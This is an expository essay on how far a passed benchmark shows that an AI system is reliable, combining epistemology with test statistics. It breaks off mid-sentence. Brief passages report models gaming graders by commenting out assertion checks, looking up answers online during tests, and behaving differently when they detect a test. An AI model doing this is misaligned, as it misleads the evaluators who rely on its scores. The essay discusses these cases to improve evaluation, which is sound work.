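# How far a passed test suite shows that an AI system is reliable

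## What a passed test suite is evidence for

A test suite, or benchmark, is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use suites to compare successive versions of an AI system. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark results have also come to influence procurement, investment and governance decisions. The people making those decisions have to judge what a good score shows about how a system will behave later.

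Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to decide refund requests. The shop refunds goods returned unused within 30 days. Staff pick 100 old requests to test the system on, and it decides 95 correctly. Does the system have a 95% chance of correctly deciding a new request that comes in tomorrow?

The system may decide tomorrow's request correctly, but its score on the 100 test requests does not establish this alone. The inference also depends on how the staff chose those requests, how they marked the decisions, and how closely tomorrow's request resembles the old ones. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ on a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, supports an inference $I$. The test run supplies only $M$, so judging a pass is mostly a matter of finding out what the assumptions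 in $A$ are and whether they are true.

### How a suite is made and scored

An item is one question or task. In the simplest suites, it is a multiple-choice question with an answer key. For an agent, meaning a system that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal, an item also includes a working environment, such as a folder of faulty code or a copy of the shop's order database. The harness is the software that gives the system its items, tools and working environment and collects its answers. The grader decides whether each answer passes, and the pass rate is the share of items passed. The target ability is what the shop wants to know about, in this case how well the system can apply the refund policy to whatever customers write.

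A grader may be a program, another AI model or a person, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the trade-offs. Programs are fast and repeatable but reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Models can mark free text, but their verdicts vary and need checking against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the grader checks. If a flight-booking agent finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked" and the grader checks only that message, the agent will pass even if there is no reservation in the database.

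Model outputs vary between runs, so evaluators often give a system several attempts, or trials, at each item. A single pass rate doesn't show this variation. The shop's system would pass about 95 out of 100 requests whether it failed the same five every time or failed any given request about one time in twenty. The difference matters to a customer who comes back. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds on three in a row only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$).

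The score also depends on the harness. Many authors use "scaffold" for the part that gives a model tools and turns its text into actions, and the same model can do better or worse under a different scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves "system" for the model and scaffold together. A company that tests a model with one scaffold and deploys it with another has tested a different system from the one it uses.

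Developers build a model by adjusting it to training data, then score it on test data. If the two overlap, the model may reproduce an answer from the training data. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, made it standard practice to separate them in the late 1980s, when it gave researchers public data for building their models and measured performance on data that had not been used to build them. A held-out set consists of test items that developers use neither to train a system nor to make choices about it. A developer who tries twenty versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best on the test items has fitted the system to those items, even without training on them. Some evaluators deal with this by keeping the items to themselves. For example, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has begun to test volunteered models on blind data in a closed environment.

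### From the score to the next case

Between "95 of 100" and "the system will probably decide tomorrow's request correctly" stand three claims:

1. The score is correct for these items.
2. The items represent the target ability.
3. The ability carries over to the cases that the system meets in use.

A score can misstate how the system did even on the 100 items themselves, because the answer key may contain mistakes or the grader may accept bad work. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found AI models that passed coding items by commenting out the assertion checks, the lines in a test that raise an error when the code misbehaves. They call this grader gaming. Such faults can also lower a score. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of technical computer tasks, showed that an agent can do the work properly and still fail if an item asks for a script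 without giving a file path and the grader looks for it at one particular path.

Even if the marking is sound, the score covers only 100 particular items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the second can be inferred from the first if the test data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them. Suppose the shop's staff took all their requests from a quiet week in March. A correctly marked score would be good evidence about similar requests, but poor evidence about the week after Christmas, when people return presents that somebody else bought. Adding another thousand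 requests from March would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be poor evidence about that week.

Benchmark items are often chosen for convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling from a defined range of tasks, while 27.0% took at least some items from readily available material.

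The system may also have the ability that the suite tests but fail to show it in real use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, uses the term external validity for whether test results hold in the real world. They may not hold if customers write in another language, attach photographs, or argue with the first decision, or if the supplier changes the model. The guidance adds a difficulty unique to AI systems, which is that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

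If all three claims hold, the shop can predict how often the system will be right, but it must still decide whether 95 in 100 is good enough. That depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does and who bears it. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from prediction to decision as a separate inference with its own conditions, including that the rule for acting on scores be fair across groups of people. They borrow the test theorist Michael Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge with several spans, where one failing span can make the whole inference fail, however solid the rest are. It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest span first.

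### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Whether test items represent an ability is partly a conceptual question, which sampling more items cannot settle. Psychologists use the term "construct" for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score is evidence about that trait. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon that a benchmark's creators want to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that the creators make from the results.

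In GSM8K, a well-known suite of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon being tested is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. To pass an item, a model has to read the story correctly and do the arithmetic as well as reason, so a failure may have little to do with reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge the suite generally valid for performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more cautious about treating that performance as evidence of "logical reasoning", which would need a separate argument. Researchers often skip this argument. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

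One way to check whether a suite measures what its name says is to compare it with other suites. Suites that measure the same thing should rank a group of models in much the same order (convergent validity), and should agree less with suites that measure something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. It finds that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. High BBQ accuracy may therefore mostly reflect reasoning skill rather than low bias. Agreement between suites is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because few benchmarks have been validated at all and two of them can share a fault.

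### Gameable cases and lookalikes

A test item is misleading when its result does not reflect the ability it is meant to test. Two kinds of misleading item inflate a score.

A gameable case is an item that a system can pass without the target ability. Suppose every request in the shop's suite that deserves a refund happens to contain the word "unopened", and hardly any of the others do. A system that approves every request containing that word will pass nearly every item without applying the policy.

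A lookalike case closely resembles one that the system gets right but needs a different answer. "The box was unopened when it arrived, and I have used the blender every day since" also contains the word "unopened", but under the policy the shop should refuse. If the suite has no such request, the score stays high and nobody learns of the weakness. A suite can therefore mislead by including gameable cases or by omitting lookalikes. The two problems are often linked, because a system that matches on "unopened" can pass every test only if the blender request is missing.

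Bean and colleagues give a real example of this kind of omission. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions will not include versions of them with large, awkward numbers, and success on the easy versions does not by itself predict success on those.

The word "unopened" is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't what makes that answer right. A system that uses a shortcut may decide a request correctly when it could easily have decided it wrongly. Philosophers exclude this kind of luck from knowledge with a "safety condition", a term unrelated to AI safety.

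Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a system's training data. It is hard to exclude because, as Song and colleagues point out, a developer may delete every exact copy of a test question and still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of it. Run-time leakage is access to the answer during the test itself, through files, tools or the web. Hamin and Edelman report that some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of security challenges, and others fetched newer versions of the code they had to repair. In both cases the final answer may be correct and the grader right to accept it, but the item no longer represents the ability it was meant to test.

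Scoring rules can also make items gameable. ImageNet, for years the leading suite for image recognition, allowed a model five guesses per picture and counted the answer as right if any guess matched the correct label. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" earn full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

A system can game a test without intending to. NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution departs from what the evaluator intended. A system can also pass a gameable item without gaming it. The shop's system may know the policy well and pass the "unopened" requests by applying it, but a system that only matches words would pass them too, so passing them doesn't show which kind of system the shop has.

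### Ranking systems and certifying one of them

A test suite can rank systems well but still be a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough. Suppose two suppliers each offer the shop a system, and the systems score 95 and 90 on the 100 requests. On a harder set of requests, they score 85 and 80. The order is the same, so a shop that only has to choose between them can do so with some confidence. But if the shop requires a score of at least 90, the better system qualifies on the first set and fails on the second.

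Hardy and colleagues express the difference in two coefficients, both running from 0 to 1. For complete systems tested on $n$ items, their formulas come down to

$$\text{ranking reliability} = \frac{S}{S + X/n}, \qquad \text{score reliability} = \frac{S}{S + (D + X)/n}.$$

$S$ is the variance between systems in underlying performance. $X$ is the variance that can change their order, for instance because one system is good at certain items, and $D$ is the variance in difficulty from item to item. The ranking formula leaves out $D$ because a hard set of items lowers every system's score together, but the score formula includes it because that shift can move a system's score across a threshold. With invented values of $S = 1$, $X = 20$, $D = 60$ and $n = 100$, ranking reliability is 0.83 and score reliability is only 0.56.

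A benchmark can rank AI systems reliably even when its absolute scores are unreliable. Hardy and colleagues found that the ranking reliability of complete systems was between about 0.94 and 0.99 on the agent benchmarks they analysed. But they concluded that the data for the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, held too little signal for any reliable absolute score. Similarly, when researchers rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in 2019 with new pictures, following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order.

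Certification also requires facts that a pass rate leaves out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields such as nuclear engineering and divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). The shop can tolerate five wrong refusals that a clerk later corrects, but it may not survive one approval that pays out a thousand times over. A pass rate counts each of these as one failed item. A certificate also needs a date and a version. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends tying any reported incident rate to a versioned description of how the evaluators measured it, since the task sample, the grader and the running conditions all affect the number.

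## When a correct result could easily have been wrong

When a refund system that only looks for the word "unopened" makes the correct decision, it does so by luck. Philosophers who study knowledge have argued for decades about people who are right in this way. Many hold that knowledge requires more than a high rate of correct answers, though they disagree about what else it requires.

### The driver among the fake barns

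Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man, Henry, driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they see. Henry has excellent eyesight, a clear view and little traffic to distract him. He points at a barn and says it is a barn. Most people would agree that he knows it is a barn.

Now suppose that the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, which look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and does not know this. He has not passed a fake yet, so he has made no mistake. But if a fake had stood where the barn stands, he would have called that a barn too. Goldman expects readers to withdraw the claim that Henry knows he is seeing a barn.

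Henry's eyesight and evidence are the same in both versions, and in both the barn causes his belief. The story therefore also counted against a theory Goldman had published nine years earlier, in which knowledge depended on a causal link between fact and belief. Goldman now proposed that a person knows a claim is true only if he can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant situation in which the claim is false. It is always possible that Henry is looking at a fake, but the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant. Goldman asks whether fakes would still matter if they were all in Sweden, and he leaves open whether any rule settles which possibilities are relevant.

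Goldman limits which confusions count. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and correctly calls it a dog. Wolves visit the same field, and Oscar would call a wolf a dog too. Goldman thinks Oscar still knows the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would produce the belief through different features. The same limit is useful for AI systems. If the shop's system wrongly approves requests with a missing order number, that is a fault, but it doesn't make the system lucky when it correctly approves a complete request on other grounds. The confusion over the used blender does count, because the word "unopened" would trigger approval there just as it does in an honest request.

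### The safety condition

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard turned this idea into a general requirement, the safety condition. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way. A nearby situation is one that could easily have been the actual one. Write $d(w,w')$ for the distance between the actual situation $w$ and another situation $w'$. A belief that $p$, formed by method $m$, is then safe when

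$$\text{for every } w' \text{ with } d(w,w')<\varepsilon:\ \text{if the person believes } p \text{ by } m \text{ in } w',\ p \text{ is true in } w'.$$

Henry's belief fails, because he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing. The belief of someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock also fails, because if they had looked a minute later, they would have got the wrong time.

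According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation, while Pritchard allows none in the very closest situations but tolerates a few in those further out.

They also differ over how to treat beliefs that could not have been false. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the coin picks the first. That equation is true in every possible situation, so the belief passes the test as written above, yet the person was lucky. Williamson and Pritchard therefore also count false beliefs in other propositions that the person could easily have reached by the same method. Applying safety to benchmarks requires this wider version, because many benchmark items have answers that could not have been different. A model that has memorised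 "714" will always be right about 42 × 17, so an evaluator has to ask it a different question, such as 43 × 17, to find out whether it was lucky.

### A detector that confuses SARS with Covid

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the safety condition to argue that a reliable model may still not give its users knowledge. Vandenburgh defines trusting a model as treating its output as sufficient grounds for belief. Many epistemologists hold that people should believe only what they know. On this view, a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and a high rate of correct outputs does not guarantee this.

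Vandenburgh supports the last step with a well-known legal puzzle. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right in most such cases, but nobody would say the court knows who did it. Some accurate models are in a similar position. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will be right about 98% of the time, whatever it has learned about the disease. Vandenburgh also discusses a Covid detector that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders in chest X-rays.

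In his clearest example, which is invented, a detector reliably tells Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. If another hospital often sees SARS, all of the detector's Covid diagnoses there are unsafe, including the correct ones, because each of those patients could easily have been a SARS patient with the same diagnosis.

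Some made-up numbers show how little of this may appear in an accuracy figure. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to the second hospital, 40 with Covid, 10 with SARS and 950 with neither, and that the detector's only mistake is to call SARS Covid. It is right about 990 of them, or 99%. But it has diagnosed Covid in 50 people, and

$$P(\text{SARS} \mid \text{diagnosis of Covid}) = \frac{10}{40+10} = 0.2.$$

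One in five of the detector's Covid diagnoses is wrong. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 1,000 Covid patients, about one in a thousand would be wrong. Its reports that a patient does not have Covid are correct in both places, so safety can differ between a system's outputs.

This calculation follows Vandenburgh's account of "nearby". He treats the patient as a random draw from the people who come to that hospital, and counts every possibility as nearby if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold. He finds that comparing inputs instead, for instance pixel by pixel, can both overstate and understate how much situations differ. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels change but the situation hardly does. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the images are identical even though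 a great deal about the world has to be different.

He treats deliberate attacks in the same way. Researchers have made image classifiers change their answer by altering a single pixel, and some authors conclude that nobody should trust a model that can be fooled like this. Vandenburgh replies that people are easy to fool too. A zookeeper could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras. He thinks only likely adversaries matter, and that a hospital can deal with them by restricting access to its images as well as by making the model harder to fool. He makes an exception for places such as social media, where operators cannot control the inputs and the owners of fake accounts have good reason to attack. The refund system is closer to social media than to the hospital, since customers write their own requests and some want refunds they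 are not owed. Misleading requests will no longer be rare once customers learn that writing "unopened" works.

Relying on an irrelevant cue does not always make an answer unsafe. Vandenburgh gives a toy model that reports whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It receives $x$ and an irrelevant number $y$, also 0 or 1, computes $z = x + 0.3xy$, and reports 1 if $z$ is above 0.5. The value of $y$ affects the calculation but can never change the answer, which is always right. So when an evaluator finds that a model responds to something it should ignore, the next step is to check whether this ever changes an answer.

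### Two beliefs that can be unsafe

The shop's manager buys the system because she believes, from its passing test score, that it is capable. When she pays a refund because the system approved it, she believes that this particular answer is right. Either belief can be wrong without the other being wrong, because she bases the first on the test score and the second on the system's decision.

A gameable case threatens the second belief directly, because a system that only matches words would pass too. Even if the system the manager tested does apply the policy, her belief is unsafe if she could easily have been testing one that only matches words. Henry's belief is unsafe for the same reason, since he sees a real barn but could not have told it from a fake. The gameable case threatens her belief about a particular answer only if the system actually follows the cue and customers fairly often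 send requests in which the cue misleads. In a shop where customers never write "unopened" about something they have used, a word-matching system gives safe answers even though it lacks the ability to apply the policy.

Leaving a lookalike out of the suite, by contrast, undermines the belief that the system is able, because nobody has seen how it handles lookalikes. The omission doesn't change any of the system's answers. A correct approval becomes unsafe when blender requests start to arrive, whether or not the suite included one, just as the Covid diagnoses become unsafe when SARS patients arrive.

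The remedies also differ. Removing the gameable requests from the test and adding blender requests makes the score better evidence of the system's ability, but doesn't change how the system decides. To protect the decisions, the shop can send every request that mentions an unopened box to a clerk, though it learns nothing about the system's ability by doing so.

### Sensitivity and severe testing

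Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity, a rival to safety, in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it, by the same method, had it been false. Similarly, a pass is sensitive if the system would not have passed had it lacked the ability.

Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, even though each looks like the contrapositive of the other, because "if A had happened, B would have happened" does not imply "if B had not happened, A would not have happened". The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Olga would have gone to the party even if Boris had gone. It does not follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had, and in the example he would have gone.

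Another difference is that safety depends on all the nearby situations and no others, while sensitivity depends only on the nearest situation in which the belief is false, however far away that is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Mary, who takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that reads 38°C and happens to be right. In the nearest situation in which her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about her temperature. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it is not safe, because in other close situations the thermometer misleads her.

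Sensitivity can also be the stricter of the two. Someone who believes that she is not a brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences, would still believe it if she were one, so her belief is insensitive. The belief may still be safe if no situation in which she is a brain in a vat is close to the actual one.

According to Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, a claim has passed a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well had the claim been false. She illustrates the opposite with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes agree with the claim that he is a good shot, but they would have done so however badly he shot. A shop does much the same if it drops the requests its system got wrong and reports the score on the rest.

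Only a true belief can be safe or sensitive, so the manager can't be certain that her belief in the system's ability is safe unless she already knows that the system is able. She can judge the severity of a test without knowing this. Severity also comes in degrees and depends on the claim being tested. If the system answers only a few of a hundred requests wrongly, it has passed a severe test of whether it is merely guessing, because a guesser would almost never do so well. The same hundred requests may not test at all whether it is matching words.

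The weakness of Mayo's standard is that a broad claim can be false in endless ways, and no test can rule out all of them. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests that Einstein's theory would also have passed. "This system can apply the refund policy" is also a broad claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing that helps with this problem. The tester defines the inference, lists the conditions it needs, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. The shop might narrow its claim to "this system decides requests correctly when the customer states the purchase date and the condition of the goods in English".

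### One pass and three verdicts

Suppose a supplier called Alder offers the shop a system that applies the policy and decides 96 of the 100 test requests correctly. Every refundable request in the suite contains the word "unopened", and there are no blender requests. The last version of Alder's system that couldn't apply the policy was an early one from two years ago, which ignored purchase dates and would have failed the suite. A rival called Birch sells a system that only checks for the word "unopened" and would also have scored 96. The shop tested Alder's system because it was a few pounds a month cheaper.

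The manager's belief that Alder's system has the ability is sensitive, because a system without it would have been like the early version and failed. But on the wider version of safety her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have tested Birch's system and wrongly drawn the same conclusion from the same score. On Sosa's version, which covers only beliefs about Alder's own system, her belief could count as safe. The suite was a severe test for ignored dates, but it could not have revealed word matching.

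Small changes to the story produce other combinations:

| The facts | Is the belief sensitive? | Is it safe? | Was it a severe test for word matching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | Yes | No | No |
| Birch left the market years ago, and nobody else sells a word matcher | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch left the market, and Alder's early version matched on "unopened" | No | Yes | No |
| As told above, but the suite has many blender requests and Alder's system passes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

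In the first three rows, the shop has the same requests and score. The verdicts on sensitivity and safety change with how Birch fares and the history of Alder's product, facts the manager may never learn. The verdict on severity changes only in the last row, where the shop has changed its test. This is a strong reason to use severity when judging whether a pass shows ability, because the manager can read the requests and work out which faults they would expose. Safety is the better standard for individual answers because it accounts for how often misleading requests come in.

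### Whether accuracy is enough

Reliabilists think that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computer simulations and argue that people should trust the results when the simulation is a reliable process. Others have extended the view to AI models. Vandenburgh acknowledges that it is attractive because people can count a model's mistakes without understanding how the model works inside. A reliabilist would worry about a model's reliance on the space above a patient's shoulders only if it led to wrong diagnoses in practice.

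Reliabilists care about how reliable a system is where people use it, so their view is not the same as accepting a benchmark score. Reliability in use is often lower than accuracy on a prepared test set. According to Vandenburgh, Durán and Formanek recognise that good test results may not be enough, and that users may also need a record of successful use, evidence of robustness or the support of experts in the field.

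A more serious difficulty is that accuracy is an average. A held-out score estimates the expected error, which Freiesleben and Zezulka write as $R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $\ell$ measures the error on one case and the average runs over every case that might come up. In the hospital with the SARS patients this average is 1%, but it doesn't show how likely a Covid diagnosis is to be wrong. A reliabilist can answer that the hospital should have measured accuracy among Covid diagnoses alone. It would have found 80%, and judging by reliability would then have led to the same warning as judging by safety.

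Much of the dispute is then about which cases to average over, and reliabilism does not settle this. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, argue that nothing in the world makes one set of cases the right one for judging a prediction. They also show how a measure of accuracy can favour the wrong system. They trained two predictors to forecast the elbow angle of a robotic arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One only followed the current angle, while the other started to rise and fall before the angle did. The first had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial, but it would be the worse choice for a controller that has to act before the arm moves.

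Some disagreement remains even when everyone averages over the same cases. A bird classifier might tell gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. Vandenburgh accepts that it could be very reliable in the real world, because gulls are usually near water, but he denies that its outputs give knowledge. If next year's pictures will be like last year's, a user loses little by agreeing with the reliabilist that reliability is enough. Vandenburgh's stricter standard is useful when the pictures may change, for example when somebody starts using the classifier in a zoo.

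### Whether the driver knows after all

Not everyone agrees that Henry lacks knowledge in the barn story. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggest that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have consistently ruled it out in this case. Sosa himself moved away from safety as a bare requirement and came to hold that a belief must be apt, meaning true because of the believer's competence. By that standard Henry has a good claim to know, since his belief is true because he can see well and recognise a barn.

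Members of the public also tend to say that someone in Henry's position knows. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues gave 234 people in New Jersey and New York a version of the case. A driver called Gerald points out a cow and then a real house, in an area where townspeople have put up false house fronts after a tornado. Participants rated whether he knew what he had seen, from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"). Among the 169 who answered two comprehension questions correctly, the average was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house, both well above the midpoint of 3. When Gerald had already come across many false fronts, the house averaged 4.51, which was not a significant change.

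People over 30 rated the house 3.64 on average and the cow 5.34, while younger people rated the two almost the same. Colaço and colleagues take no position on who is right.

These findings weaken the part of Vandenburgh's argument that depends on what counts as knowledge. If Henry knows that he sees a barn, then perhaps a doctor can know that a correctly diagnosed patient has Covid, even on a ward with many SARS patients. But one Covid diagnosis in five would still be wrong on that ward, and the hospital would still need a second test. The risk of error is the same whether or not the correct diagnoses count as knowledge, so an evaluator can use the safety condition to find such risks without first settling what knowledge is.

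### How near is nearby

There is no agreed measure of which situations count as nearby. Williamson acknowledges that his version of safety is circular, because whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. He offers safety as a model of how knowledge is structured and warns against using it as a procedure for deciding cases.

"In the same way" is just as hard to define. Williamson describes methods so finely that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf count as different methods. For an AI system, the same method could mean the same model, the same model with the same instructions and tools, or only the same model on requests of a certain length. If the evaluator describes the method finely enough, every failure will belong to some other method and every correct answer will look safe. The evaluator should settle on a description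 before seeing the results.

Vandenburgh's threshold lets a user estimate nearness, but probability doesn't match people's judgements about knowledge very well. Most people would deny that someone knows her lottery ticket will lose, although its chance of winning is tiny. Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 refund decisions has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, each may fall below the threshold, yet the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Williamson avoids this by insisting that safety means no risk in any close situation. Few AI systems could meet that standard, since their outputs vary from run to run.

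A user therefore has to choose a threshold, and it makes sense to base it on the harm a mistake would do. The shop can get the frequencies from its own records, for example by searching last year's requests for those that mention an unopened box but still deserve a refusal. If it finds three among 40,000, it can reasonably let the system decide and accept an occasional bad refund. If it finds 800, it needs to know how the system handles them before it relies on any approval that mentions an unopened box.

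## Calculating what a clean pass rules out

If 2% of the shop's requests (800 of last year's 40,000) mention an unopened box but should be refused, its 100 test requests may still include none of them. The shop can calculate how likely that is if the staff picked each test request independently and at random from all incoming requests.

### The chance of missing a kind of case

Let $q$ be the share of real use that a kind of case makes up. Each test item has a chance of $1-q$ of being something else, so the chance that $n$ independent items all miss it is

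$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-q)^n.$$

If the system fails on a fraction $q$ of requests, a suite of $n$ requests drawn at random has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of including none of those failures. With $q = 2\%$ and 100 items, that chance is about 13%. With $q = 1\%$, it is about 37% for 100 items and 5% for 300. If the system fails on only three requests in 40,000, even a suite of 300 will miss them about 98% of the time.

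A shop usually gets more than one kind of odd request. If there are ten kinds and each makes up 1% of use, the chance that a suite of 300 lacks at least one of them is about 40%. A suite can also include a kind of request and still miss the system's weakness on it. If blender requests make up 1% of use and the system wrongly approves half of them, these failures occur in 0.5% of use. The chance that 300 items show no such failure is then $0.995^{300}$, or 22%.

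### From no failures to an upper bound

The manager doesn't know the system's failure rate, but she can use the same formula to limit it. If the system fails a share $p$ of cases like those in the suite, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of passing all $n$ items. She looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean pass would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

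The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three, which the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. With no failures in 100 items, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and with none in 300 it is about 1%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of the series died or lost a limb because of a major blood vessel injury. The highest risk compatible with the results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000, depending on the series.

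In Mayo's terms, 300 clean items are a severe test of the claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, because a system that failed more often would have had at least a 95% chance of being caught. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the manager had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between a system that fails at rate $p$ and one that fails half as often. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the better system takes 458 clean items at $p = 1\%$ and 46,049 at $p = 0.01\%$.

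A single failure lowers the reliability that a test can certify. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses 299 long inputs to certify 99% reliability, which is just enough if the model makes no errors. One error lowers the certified reliability to 98.4%, and certifying 99% with one error allowed takes 473 inputs. The tester should choose between these plans in advance. If the tester plans for 299 inputs with no errors, sees one error and then extends the test to 473, a system that fails 1% of the time will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

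Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure to support a rate of one in a billion. The paper proposes proving mathematically that the program handles most inputs correctly and sampling only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of use, 30 million runs are enough.

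### Why near-copies add little

All these figures are valid only if the items are independent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models. The tool had no failures in 604 cases, and the paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases of the kind tested. But each case pairs a prompt with one of four AI models, and a prompt that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others, so the cases are probably not independent. If every prompt went to all four models, there were only 151 different prompts, and counting prompts instead of cases would give a bound of about 2%.

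Survey statisticians have a standard correction for items that come in groups. If $n$ items come in groups of $m$, the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is called the design effect. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every item in a group has the same result.

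Suppose the shop's staff write 30 requests and reword each one to make a group of 10. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective number of items is $300/5.5$, or about 55, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 5.5% instead of 1%. Further rewording would hardly help, because with 30 groups and this correlation the effective number can never exceed 60.

The 5.5% is only a rough guide because, as Kaur points out, the design effect corrects a variance, and the effective number of items isn't a real count of trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. For the shop's 30 groups, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%, more than three times the 1% the staff would get by counting every item.

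Correlations in real benchmarks range from very high to very low. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 variants of a question for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 within a rule. Its thousands of questions are therefore equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between school mathematics problems made from the same template, but only about 0.03 between coding tasks from the same software project.

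The shop can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean pass, because every result is the same. Qiu recommends estimating it from earlier systems' results on the same suite, or from a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources.

### Error bars when some items fail

The shop's system actually got 95 of its 100 requests right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to report the uncertainty in such a score, and much of the later work starts from that paper. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. For a pass rate $s$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

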